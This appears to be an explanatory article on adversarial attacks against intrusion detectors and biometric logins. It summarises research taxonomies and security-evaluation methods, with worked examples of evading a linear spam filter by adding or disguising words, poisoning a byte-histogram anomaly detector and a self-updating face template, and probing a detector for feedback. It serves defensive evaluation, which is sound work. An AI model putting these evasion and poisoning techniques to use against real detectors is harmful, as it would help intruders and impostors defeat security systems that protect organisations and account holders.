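# Adversarial Evasion of Intrusion Detection and Biometric Authentication

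## What do intrusion detectors and biometric systems decide, and what is evasion?

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) inspects network traffic and raises an alarm, or blocks the traffic, when it looks hostile. A biometric authentication system compares a face, a fingerprint or another personal trait with one on record and lets the person in when the two are close enough. Both classify inputs as legitimate or illegitimate, and evasion means altering an input so that such a system lets it through. An intruder wants hostile traffic to pass as ordinary traffic, and an impostor wants to pass as the owner of an account. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, group the two with spam filtering as applications whose inputs an adaptive adversary deliberately manipulates.

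### Features, scores and thresholds

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It works on a list of numbers that describe the object, called features, rather than on the object itself. Features include the duration of a connection or the positions of the ridge endings in a fingerprint. Researchers call the set of all such descriptions the feature space, and the actual packets, faces and fingers the problem space.

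A function f maps the feature vector x to a single score, and the system compares that score with a threshold t to make its decision. In a NIDS, a high score usually means hostile traffic, so the system raises an alarm when f(x) ≥ t, and an intruder needs to keep the score below t. In a biometric system, a high score means a good match, so the system accepts the user when f(x) ≥ t, and an impostor needs to raise the score to at least t.

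Suppose a fingerprint matcher scores 1,000 attempts by rightful users and 1,000 by impostors on a scale from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 60, it accepts 990 rightful attempts and 20 impostor attempts. Raising the threshold to 80 reduces these to 930 and 1. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts accepted, which falls from 2% to 0.1%. The genuine acceptance rate (GAR) is the share of rightful attempts accepted, which falls from 99% to 93%. The false rejection rate is 100% minus the GAR. As long as the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold can eliminate both false acceptances and false rejections.

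A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. These rates are GAR and FAR for a biometric system, and detection rate and false alarm rate for a NIDS. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, notes that every detector's curve includes two corners. At the first, the detector flags nothing, so it has no detections and no false alarms. At the second, it flags everything, so it detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on every benign event. A better detector's curve rises more steeply from the first corner.

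A threshold of 60 has no meaning until somebody has measured the error rates that go with it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that some developers score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that a similarity score is not a probability of a match.

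### One connection through an intrusion detector

When a computer on the internet connects to a company's web server, it sends traffic as packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which holds the content. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical deployment in which the router at the border of the company's network forwards all incoming traffic to the NIDS.

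A pre-processing step groups the packets into flows. IPFIX, the internet standard for exporting flow records, defines a flow as the packets that pass an observation point within a certain time and share a set of properties. *Improving Network Flow Definition and Applicability* (2018) explains that these properties can be header values or characteristics of the packet itself, such as its length. The flow record for the connection to the web server might contain a duration of 12 seconds, 40 packets in, 55 packets out, and the number of bytes in each direction. These statistics are the features, which the model turns into a score. If the score crosses the threshold, an alert goes to a human analyst, who decides whether it deserves attention.

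The first generation of NIDS inspected payloads instead of flow statistics. Payload inspection can be more accurate, as Apruzzese and colleagues say, but it fails on encrypted traffic and requires a lot of computation for every packet. Flow statistics take up little storage and are better for privacy because they leave out the content. But the model can't distinguish between two connections with the same statistics, even if they carried different content.

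Detectors also differ in how they define hostile activity. A signature detector looks for patterns that people have written down from known attacks, so it misses attacks that have no signature. Loosening a signature to cover more variants also makes it fire more often on harmless traffic, so the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms applies even where there is no visible score. An anomaly detector uses a description of normal behaviour and treats departures from it as suspect. Axelsson traces the idea to an early technical report by James P. Anderson, who proposed detecting the use of stolen accounts by looking for activity at odd hours or in abnormal volumes. Such a detector can detect an attack that nobody has described before, but its accuracy depends on how well normal behaviour has been defined, and it may flag unusual activity that is harmless.

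A trained classifier learns the boundary between benign and hostile traffic from labelled examples of both. An organisation can use its own regular traffic as the benign examples, take hostile ones from simulated attacks or outside security feeds, and retrain as the network changes. In practice, trained classifiers and anomaly detectors overlap, since many anomaly detectors also learn from data what normal traffic looks like. The most elaborate model is not always the best, and Apruzzese and colleagues call the superiority of deep learning in this field "still questionable".

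### Why a small false alarm rate is still large

A NIDS that inspects 1,000,000 harmless flows a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 1,000 false alarms, or about one every minute and a half. How much these false alarms matter depends on how many real attacks are mixed in with them.

Axelsson worked this out for a small installation whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, make 20 hostile records in a million, a base rate of p = 0.00002. With a detection rate D and a false alarm rate F, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

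P(intrusion | alarm) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Because harmless records outnumber hostile ones 50,000 to one, F dominates the result.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million records | Share of alarms that are real, if D = 100% | The same, if D = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 67% | 58% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten greatly raises the share of alarms that are real, while catching every intrusion instead of 70% of them barely changes it. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions, and expected a security officer who sees mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate is an assumption. The records are computer logs rather than network flows,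 but the same formula applies to flows. It also explains why NIDS operators set the threshold high and accept missed attacks, which gives an intruder some room to avoid detection.

### One login through a biometric system

A biometric system first enrols each user by recording a trait, extracting features from it and storing them as a template with the person's identity. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system verifies the user at a later login. The user claims an identity and presents the trait to a sensor. The system compares the new measurement with the template stored for that identity, computes a matching score and confirms the claim if the score is at or above a threshold.

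The score is never perfect even for the right person, because a finger lands at a slightly different angle each time and sensors add noise. Designers therefore have to choose which error to tolerate, and they generally choose the opposite of what the operator of a NIDS would. A rightful user who fails can try again or type a password, so according to NIST, in its digital identity guidelines of July 2025, the threshold usually favours few false matches. The guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, where an earlier version, as Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported, had asked for 1 in 1,000. For false non-matches they recommend a rate below 5%, which is 500 times as lenient. (A false match rate counts single comparisons by the algorithm. FAR counts whole login transactions,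 which may include several tries.)

At an FAR of 0.001, a system accepts one impostor attempt in 1,000, so a service that receives a million impostor attempts accepts 1,000 of them. The risk to a single account seems small, particularly if the system slows down after five failures, as NIST requires of systems that do not check for fakes. If those five tries were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.5%. But one impostor's tries are not independent, because someone whose face resembles the owner's will resemble it on every try.

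All of this concerns verification, where the system compares one measurement with one template. Identification works without a claimed identity. The system compares a new image, the probe, with every template in a gallery, for instance a watchlist of people barred from a shop, and each extra entry is another chance of a false match. If the search consists of N separate comparisons, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a person who is not on the list matches somebody who is:

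FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Here FMR is the false match rate of one comparison and FPIR is the false positive identification rate. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a list of 1,000 people produces a false match in 9.5% of such searches, and a list of 10,000 in 63%. A significant minority of algorithms search differently and do not follow the formula, and for some of them the FPIR hardly depends on the size of the list. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the face recognition system of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches.

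A watchlist also reverses the evader's goal from getting a match, as when trying to enter another person's account, to avoiding one. Someone who was refused a visa and applies again under a new name wants a low score, as a network intruder does.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier accepts it as legitimate. The classifier itself stays as it was. The altered input is an adversarial example, meaning an input that somebody has changed on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the usual way of posing the problem, which is as an optimisation from the attacker's side. For the network intruder it can be written as

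minimise f(x′) subject to x′ ∈ A(x)

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, and A(x) the set of alterations open to the attacker. An impostor would maximise f instead. In research on images, A(x) often contains only changes too small for a person to notice. That is a poor fit for network traffic, where the altered packets have to go on doing whatever the intruder sent them to do, and what A(x) should contain is a large part of the dispute over how dangerous these attacks are.

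Poisoning happens before evasion, when the attacker changes the data a classifier learns from so that it later makes errors the attacker wants. An attacker may be able to do this to a detector whose owner retrains it on fresh traffic. In principle, an attacker could also poison a biometric system that updates its templates from recent logins to keep up with an ageing face, a practice NIST's guidelines allow.

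Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. Few real intruders know this much, and evaluators use the assumption mainly to test a system in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. Some systems return a score, which the attacker can use to check whether a change to the input helped. Others return only "accepted" or "rejected" (hard-label feedback), which makes the search for a successful input slower. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know which features the model uses but not how it weighs them.

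### Why test accuracy does not measure security

Biometric software has become extremely accurate on ordinary data. Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark* reported in May 2026 that the company Dermalog was one of two participants in its category to miss nobody in NIST's fingerprint identification tests at a false positive rate of 0.001 or less. That result doesn't show how the same software would respond to a moulded copy of a finger.

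To test a system, a developer collects examples, trains on some of them and measures errors on the rest, sometimes repeating this with different splits. Biggio and colleagues point out that all such methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data in operation follow the same distribution as the collected data. The error rate is an average over that distribution, so each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it appeared in the collection. An adversary can choose inputs in different proportions. Suppose a detector misses one hostile flow in 1,000 in testing, and all the missed flows share a rare combination of duration and size. For an intruder who can produce that combination at will, the miss rate is close to 100%, even though the test result was correct.

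FAR is measured with zero-effort impostors, people who present their own face or finger under somebody else's name. One reason NIST gives for not relying on biometrics alone is that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation. To measure how well a system resists fakes, evaluators need the spoof false acceptance rate (SFAR), the share of impostor attempts with a fake trait that the system accepts at the same threshold. GAR does not change, because rightful users still present their own fingers. A system can therefore have an excellent ROC curve and still accept a large share of fakes.

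It can also have an excellent ROC curve and a low SFAR. Accuracy on ordinary data is not evidence of weakness either. Apruzzese and colleagues worry that defenders may conclude that every learned detector is unreliable because so many papers report successful attacks on them. They reject that conclusion because much of that work gives the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, or unlimited tries against it, that a real intruder would not have.

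## How can one method test the security of both?

A developer can test how well a classifier resists people who try to fool it by simulating their attacks before real ones occur. Biggio and colleagues turned this idea into a fixed procedure. The developer describes an attacker, works out how that attacker would change the data, builds a data set with those changes, and measures the classifier's performance on it with the usual error rates. The same procedure works for an intrusion detector and a fingerprint matcher because no step depends on whether the data describe network packets or fingerprints.

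The alternative is to wait for real attacks and respond to them. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, illustrate this with image spam. In 2006 and 2007, spammers evaded text filters by putting their messages in attached pictures. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam pictures and software that reads text in images. Spammers defeated both by adding random noise to the pictures, and researchers then trained classifiers on visual features. Image spam later declined, perhaps because of the new filters and perhaps because the pictures cost too much to make and send. In this reactive arms race, designers learn only from attacks that have already happened. Roli and colleagues want designers to run a proactive arms race as well, by simulating likely attacks and fixing the serious weaknesses before release. They expect this to delay real attackers,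 who would need more time and skill, but not to stop them for good.

### Early taxonomies of attacks

A simulation has to start from some idea of what attacks there are. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts them along three axes, using an intrusion detector as the running example. The paper uses "attack" only for an attempt on the learning system and "intrusion" for an attempt on the computers it protects. This distinction is useful because an intruder may do both.

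The influence axis separates causative attacks, such as poisoning, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, such as evasion, which target the trained classifier without changing its training. On the security violation axis, an integrity attack gets hostile inputs classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. An attacker might make a detector reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any error of the right kind.

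*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information. It also described the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know that choice, picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data the classifier later receives. The algorithm is then trained, and an evaluator compares its predictions with the true labels.

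Their attack on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, shows why an attacker would want an availability violation. The attacker sends emails containing many ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, it starts to reject legitimate mail that contains the same words. A user who loses enough mail may turn the filter off, which lets the spam through. A dishonest business could also use the attack to keep customers' orders from reaching a competitor.

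### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

A developer who has classified an attack as causative, indiscriminate and aimed at integrity still doesn't know how many training samples to corrupt, or how. Biggio and colleagues address this by modeling an attacker who acts rationally to reach a goal, with some knowledge of the classifier and some control over the data.

The attacker's goal combines a security violation (integrity, availability or privacy) with a degree of specificity (targeted or indiscriminate), and is a quantity the attacker tries to maximise or minimise. An indiscriminate integrity attacker maximises the share of hostile samples that the classifier accepts as legitimate. A targeted privacy attacker might try to reconstruct one enrolled user's biometric trait from the system's decisions, using as few queries as possible.

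Knowledge has five items:

- the training data
- the set of features
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function, for example a linear one
- the decision function itself, with its parameters
- any feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it gives to the attacker's queries.

Capability has four:

- whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the data that the classifier sees in use
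- whether, and how far, the attack changes the proportions of legitimate and hostile samples (the class priors)
- how many samples, and which ones, the attacker controls in each class
- which features the attacker can change, and by how much.

The last item depends on the application. Some features depend on each other and cannot change separately, and a hostile sample must still work after it is changed. Network traffic needs separate treatment because an intruder controls only part of what a detector measures.

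Once the developer has settled these points, the strategy follows by optimisation. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write it in a general form, which in slightly different notation is

D* = argmax E(D′, θ), subject to D′ ∈ Φ(D)

Here D is the attacker's initial set of samples, Φ(D) is the set of modifications the attacker can make to it, θ is the attacker's knowledge, and E measures how well the modified samples D′ serve the attacker's goal. The solution gives the values needed for the simulation, which are the new class proportions, the fraction of each class that the attacker manipulates, and how the features of those samples change.

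How much knowledge a test should grant the attacker depends partly on what the defender can keep secret. A white-box test may assume more than real attackers know, but Roli and colleagues point out that a good result against a less informed attacker holds only while the secrets are kept. Researchers therefore often assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm. Biggio and Roli also doubt that anybody attacks with no knowledge at all. Even a black-box attacker has to know roughly what kind of features the system uses, because adding code that never runs to a malicious program, for example, won't help it evade a detector that monitors what programs do when they run.

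Stating the threat model makes a security claim testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a security claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

### From an attacker to a test set

The next step is to turn the description into data. Let Y be the true class of a sample, legitimate (L) or malicious (M), and X its feature vector. Biggio and colleagues add a variable A, which is true (T) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false (F) otherwise. (This A is unrelated to A(x), the set of permitted alterations in the earlier formula for evasion.) They then write the distribution of the data as

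p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A)

Each factor matches one part of the strategy. The factor p(Y) gives the class proportions, p(A|Y) gives the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and p(X|Y, A) describes the samples with and without manipulation. Training and test data each have their own version of these factors, since an attack may affect only one of the two sets. Whatever the attack doesn't change keeps the distribution of the originally collected data, so the stationarity assumption still holds for that part, though it fails for the data as a whole.

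For a given class, the model gives a mixture:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A = T) p(A = T|Y) + p(X|Y, A = F) p(A = F|Y)

Suppose 10% of the flows in a test are hostile and the attacker manipulates half of those. A test set of 10,000 flows then has about 9,000 legitimate flows, 500 ordinary hostile ones and 500 manipulated ones. If the detector misses 2% of the ordinary hostile flows and 60% of the manipulated ones, its miss rate under attack is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 60% = 31%, compared with the 2% a developer would have reported after testing only on the collected traffic.

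The algorithm that builds such a set repeats four steps until the set is large enough:

1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw a value a, manipulated or not, from p(A|Y = y).
3. Draw a feature vector x from p(X|Y = y, A = a).
4. Add the pair (x, y) to the set.

The third step needs a distribution for manipulated samples, and usually nobody can write one down. The algorithm instead draws at random, with replacement, from a set of simulated attack samples. The developer can produce that set with any technique that suits the application, including the many already devised for single attacks. The same procedure can therefore handle both altered packets and fake fingerprints.

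Some poisoning attacks need a small change to the algorithm, because the attacker calculates each new sample from the current training set. The algorithm then draws all the values of y and a before it fills in the untouched samples and adds the attack samples one at a time. For a biometric system with several matchers, A becomes a list of variables, one for each kind of fake.

The developer makes several ordinary training/test splits of the collected data and, in each one, applies the algorithm to whichever part the attack affects. They then train and test as usual and average the results over the splits.

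### Performance against attack strength

A single test set measures performance against only one attacker, and nobody knows in advance how strong the real attacker will be. The developer therefore repeats the test with increasingly strong attacks and plots performance against attack strength. Biggio and Roli call the result a security evaluation curve. Depending on the application, strength can be measured by the number of words changed in an email, the size of the change to an image, or the percentage of the training data that the attacker supplies. The curve's value at zero strength is the ordinary test result. A classifier that performs slightly worse at zero strength may be the better choice if its performance declines more slowly as attacks get stronger.

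The curve can also show where a defence stops working. Biggio and Roli tested the vision system of a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One version rejected any image whose features lay too far from the training examples. This helped against small changes to the image but caused a few extra errors when there was no attack. Under larger changes, the altered image's features became indistinguishable from those of the object it was supposed to imitate, so the rejection rule no longer helped, a failure that a test using only small changes would have missed.

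Biggio and Roli object to the common idea that an adversarial example should differ as little as possible from the original. The smallest change that produces an error shows how sensitive a classifier is. But an attacker who can change 20 words in a message has no reason to stop at four, even if four are enough to get it past the filter, because a message that barely passes might fail after a slight adjustment to the filter. They recommend simulating an attacker who uses the full stated capability to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

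### A spam filter, step by step

The spam filter of Biggio and colleagues represents an email by the words in it. Feature x_i is 1 if word i occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The filter is linear, so every word has a fixed weight w_i, and the score is

g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n + w_0

where w_0 is a constant. The filter treats the email as legitimate if g(x) is below zero. Words typical of spam have positive weights and words typical of ordinary mail have negative ones.

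The simulated spammer wants as much spam as possible to get through, which makes this an indiscriminate integrity attack. The spammer knows the features, the weights and the threshold, so knowing the training data or seeing the filter's decisions would not help further. The spammer cannot touch the training data or the legitimate mail, but can add or disguise any words in a spam email, up to n_max in total. Adding a word changes its feature from 0 to 1, and disguising one, for instance by misspelling it, changes its feature from 1 to 0.

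The spammer can find the best attack without a search, because each change moves the score by exactly the weight of the word, whatever the other words are. The spammer goes through the words in order of the size of their weights, disguises those with positive weights, adds those with negative weights, and stops at n_max. Take an email that contains "prize" (weight +2.0), "cheap" (+1.5), "click" (+0.5) and "meeting" (−0.4), with w_0 = −1.0. Its score is 2.6, so it is spam. Disguising "prize" lowers the score to 0.6, and adding "agenda", with a weight of −1.8, lowers it to −1.2, so two changes are enough. If no word had a weight larger than 0.5 in either direction, an email with the same score would need at least six. Biggio and Roli recount that designers of spam filters tried to exploit this even before 2010 by training linear classifiers to spread their weights more evenly.

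Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails, in chronological order, from a public collection called TREC 2007. They trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the rest. They compared eight models, which learned their weights with either a support vector machine (SVM) or logistic regression and used 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. Because losing a legitimate email is worse than receiving a spam one, they measured only the area under the part of the ROC curve with false positive rates up to 10%. This area is at most 0.1, and an area of zero means that the filter catches no spam at any of those settings.

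Without an attack, the eight models performed almost equally well, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy could have picked any of them. As n_max rose, their results fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the rest at every attack strength, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The experiment gives a developer much more reason to prefer this model than to trust it, because all eight models' results fell to zero after 30 to 50 changed words.

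The spammer in this test is stronger than most real ones, who would have to guess the weights. The researchers also changed the feature vectors directly instead of rewriting emails. The two are equivalent for a filter that only records which words occur. This shortcut is much riskier for network traffic, where the altered features may not match any packets that anyone could send.

### Poisoning an intrusion detector

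The network example of Biggio and colleagues is a poisoning attack, so it says nothing about how well the detector resists evasion.

The detector looks for anomalies in single packets. It counts how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in a packet's payload and uses the histogram as its features. A one-class SVM learns a region that contains the normal packets, without any hostile examples. The operator periodically retrains the detector on traffic collected during operation, assuming that it is normal. A signature detector may first remove known intrusions from this traffic.

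This gives the attacker an opportunity, provided that the poisoned packets do no visible harm during collection, because an operator would throw away data collected while systems were malfunctioning. Harmless packets can still look like intrusions to the classifier because the histogram ignores the order of the bytes. A packet with an intrusion's bytes in scrambled order has exactly the same features as the intrusion but no longer does anything. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker would use such packets. They did not construct any, but gave the poisoned samples the same feature values as the intrusions in the test set. Their attacker knows the features and that the classifier is a one-class model, but does not know its parameters or the training data, and gets no feedback.

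The developer in this example has to choose gamma (γ), a setting that controls how quickly a training packet's influence fades with distance. In the standard formula for this kind of SVM, the influence at distance d is exp(−γd²). At a distance where γ = 0.01 leaves 90% of the influence, γ = 0.5 leaves only about 0.5%. Raising gamma lets the model follow the training data more closely but makes it less smooth.

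The researchers used about 1.7 million legitimate packets that a web server had received over five days in 2006, plus 205 hostile packets from a public collection. They trained on the first 20,000 packets of the first day and tested on the first 20,000 of the second day plus all the hostile ones. They then added poisoned samples until these made up half of the training set, and stopped there because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the data.

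With clean training data, γ = 0.5 gave slightly better results than γ = 0.01. But its performance dropped sharply as hostile packets were added, and it was already worse than γ = 0.01 when they made up about 1% of the training data (roughly 200 packets added to 20,000 legitimate ones). With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the hostile share passed 30% (about 8,600 packets), and then it declined only slightly.

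The poisoned samples lie far from normal traffic. A model with a high gamma forms a separate peak of "normality" around each training sample, including the poisoned ones, and the later intrusions fall on those peaks. A smoother model gives much lower normality values in that part of the feature space, so the intrusions still stand out.

Biggio and colleagues conclude that the developer should accept the small loss in accuracy and choose a gamma of 0.01, unless an attacker could not realistically supply more than 1% of the training data. The experiment cannot show whether an attacker could supply that much. At the server's average rate, 20,000 packets represent less than an hour and a half of traffic, so 200 extra packets would not be hard to send to a public web server. A training set covering several weeks of traffic would be harder to poison this way. The experiment also compares only two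 values of gamma on data from one server, and its poisoned samples match the later intrusions perfectly, which is the best case for the attacker.

Huang and colleagues describe a slower form of poisoning, against a detector that looks for unusual traffic volumes across a whole network. To hide a later flood of traffic, the attacker adds extra traffic along the same route while the detector is being trained, so that it learns to treat large swings there as normal. When the attacker increased the extra traffic by 5% or 15% a week, the detector's miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. An increase of 1% a week took much longer but was less conspicuous. The attack's strength therefore depends on both the amount of traffic added and how long the attacker is willing to wait, and a test that covers a single retraining would miss the gradual version.

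### Three scenarios in one scheme

The remaining example in the 2014 paper concerns a login that checks both face and fingerprint, against an impostor who can fake one of them. Biggio and colleagues describe all three cases with the same entries:

| | Spam filter | Face and fingerprint login | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Evasion | Evasion with a fake trait | Poisoning |
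| Security violation | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Specificity | Indiscriminate | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
| Attacker's knowledge | Features, weights and threshold | Victim's identity and the traits in use | Features and the use of a one-class model |
| Hostile share of training data | As collected | As collected | Set by the attacker, up to 50% |
| Hostile training samples manipulated | None | None | All |
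| Hostile test samples manipulated | All | All | None |
| Legitimate samples manipulated | None | None | None |

The scheme covers both poisoning and evasion, whether the target is a network or a biometric system. Roli and colleagues apply it to the poisoning of a face verification system that updates its templates. The system stores the average of five images of each user. When a new image resembles this average closely enough, it replaces the oldest of the five. The attacker wants to submit as few fake images as possible before being able to log in as the victim without one. In the more realistic of two versions, the attacker does not know the stored template but has found a similar photograph of the victim, for example on a social network.

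Each fake image shifts the average a little towards the attacker's face. Halfway through the sequence, the attacker had a high chance of getting in. The victim's acceptance rate also fell quickly, so an attack on integrity damaged availability too. An attacker with perfect knowledge needed fewer images. These results come from a single pair of attacker and victim, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

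### The scheme in NIST's current taxonomy

NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning uses the same categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) aims to unify earlier classifications under standard terms. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The split between training and deployment stages corresponds to the older division into causative and exploratory attacks. The three goals are still to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. The attacker's knowledge, previously listed item by item, is now classed as white-box, gray-box or black-box.

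The list of attacker capabilities has grown to six. An attacker may control the training data, the test data, the model's parameters or the learning algorithm's source code, and may be able to query the model. The sixth entry is a restriction on control of the training data, where the attacker can insert samples but cannot choose their labels. The additions reflect how developers now obtain their models, which are often built by others. Backdoor poisoning, for example, usually requires control of both training and test data, because the attacker trains the model to react to a hidden pattern and later adds that pattern to an input. Some availability attacks require only queries and don't have to cause errors, because they make the model slow or expensive to run.

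The word "targeted" has changed its meaning. Barreno and colleagues use it for attacks that concern particular inputs, while Vassilev and colleagues use it for evasion attacks in which the attacker chooses the model's wrong answer. Biggio and Roli separate the two ideas by calling the choice of a wrong answer "error specificity". This choice makes no difference for a detector with only two answers, but in a face recognition system that searches a list of people, it distinguishes someone who wants to pass as a particular person from someone who only wants not to be recognised.

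### Attacks that nobody thought of

A what-if test covers the attacks the developer thought of. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary. They also leave out attacks on physical equipment, so the framework does not cover an impostor who tampers with the fingerprint sensor.

Even when the type of attack is known, a security test can give a false result if the simulated attack is weak. Biggio and Roli describe a detector of malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov proposed in 2013. The detector used an SVM with the same type of kernel as the intrusion detector above. The most aggressive evasion its designers could think of succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the model's complicated nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

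Šrndić and Laskov had used an attack suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and other researchers then used the gradient of the detector's score to find the direction in feature space that lowers the score fastest, and altered samples in that direction. This also evaded nonlinear SVMs and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Their earlier figure of 0.025% was accurate, but only for the attack they had first tried.

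A test that assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge gives a true worst case only if the simulated attacker makes the best possible use of that knowledge. For the linear spam filter, one can show that no other choice of words lowers the score further. Most nonlinear models have no such guarantee, so a high score under attack may only mean that the search for a successful input was poor.

A mathematical proof of security would cover attacks that nobody has tried, but Biggio and colleagues note that it needs a complete model of the problem and the adversary's behaviour, which is very hard to produce for a real application. Their own method avoids this difficulty, but its results depend on the data used, and it offers only general guidance on how to simulate an attack in a particular field. Two teams can therefore follow it correctly and get results that cannot be compared. Vassilev and colleagues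 find such results routine in research on defences, because papers start from different assumptions and there are few reliable benchmarks. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, including with attacks that did not exist when they designed it. This is slow and difficult, and many defences that looked strong when published soon failed against a new kind of attack.

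## What can the attacker know, change and observe in each domain?

A network intruder usually can't see whether the detector has raised an alarm, while an impostor at a login learns the result within seconds. They also differ in what they can know beforehand and what they can change. A test that gives one of them the other's abilities may measure an attack that few attackers could carry out.

Apruzzese and colleagues assume that the intruder already controls at least one computer inside the monitored network and wants to keep and extend that access without detection. They consider five "powers", which are forms of knowledge or control concerning the detector's training data, its feature set, its trained model, its feedback (which they call the oracle), and the depth at which the intruder can manipulate the data. They judge each power by what an intruder would have to do to get it in a real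 organisation.

### The detector's training data, model and features

Read access to the training data would let an intruder train a copy of the detector, and write access would let them poison the data. Apruzzese and colleagues consider both unlikely. An organisation that builds its own detector keeps the data on a well-protected machine, often in a part of the network that infected computers cannot reach. If it buys the detector, the vendor keeps the data, so the intruder would have to break into the vendor too, which would let them attack all of its customers.

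Apruzzese and colleagues also call poisoning through periodic retraining unfeasible without read access, because the intruder cannot check whether the new training set contains the poisoned samples. But this shows only that the attack is unreliable. An intruder can still send the traffic without that confirmation, and the simulated attacker who poisoned the byte-histogram detector also got no feedback.

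Only administrators can log in to the machine that runs the trained model, and few other devices can contact it. An intruder who gained access would still have to read the model's code, which may be unreadable in a commercial product, and which an in-house team may keep on another machine. White-box attacks are therefore unlikely too. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude intruders who can modify the detector, because such intruders have easier ways to reach their goal than disguising traffic.

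Features are easier to discover because an intruder can guess them. These detectors all analyse packets or statistics derived from them, so their feature sets overlap, and an expert can assume that a flow-based detector probably measures duration and byte counts. Learning the full feature set is much harder. Even a stolen copy of the training data may not reveal it, since an organisation can store raw packets and compute the features just before training. Apruzzese and colleagues consider partial knowledge realistic and think few intruders would know nothing. *PLAA* (2026), which proposes a packet-level attack on deep-learning detectors, assumes the attacker knows neither the features nor the model.

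### Who sees the alarm

A NIDS sends its alerts to the security administrator's console, so the intruder does not see them. An analyst may later block the infected computer, but this can take a long time, and the intruder may not be able to tell which traffic caused it.

Apruzzese and colleagues identify three situations in which the intruder can observe the verdict:

- The organisation has connected the NIDS to a system that automatically blocks traffic it classifies as hostile. The intruder can then check which messages from the infected computer arrive at an outside server.
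- The intruder has access to the detector's logs or console, which is unlikely for the same reasons as access to the model.
- The organisation uses a commercial NIDS, and the intruder buys the same product and tests traffic against it in private.

Automatic blocking is common, but it reveals what the NIDS detects only if the intruder knows that the block came from the NIDS and that the operator has set it to block this kind of traffic. Otherwise, a message that gets through may still have triggered an alert. An intruder who buys the product can query it without limit, but must first learn which product the organisation uses and then imitate the organisation's network. Even then, the copy's settings may differ from the original's.

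Collecting the answers also puts the intruder at risk of being caught, because every query adds suspicious traffic and a burst of queries may set off simpler detectors that only look for unusual volumes. Spreading the queries over days or weeks makes each one less conspicuous but gives the defenders more time to find the intruder. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a motivated intruder may get a few uncertain answers, and that unlimited feedback is realistic only with a commercial product or a compromised detector.

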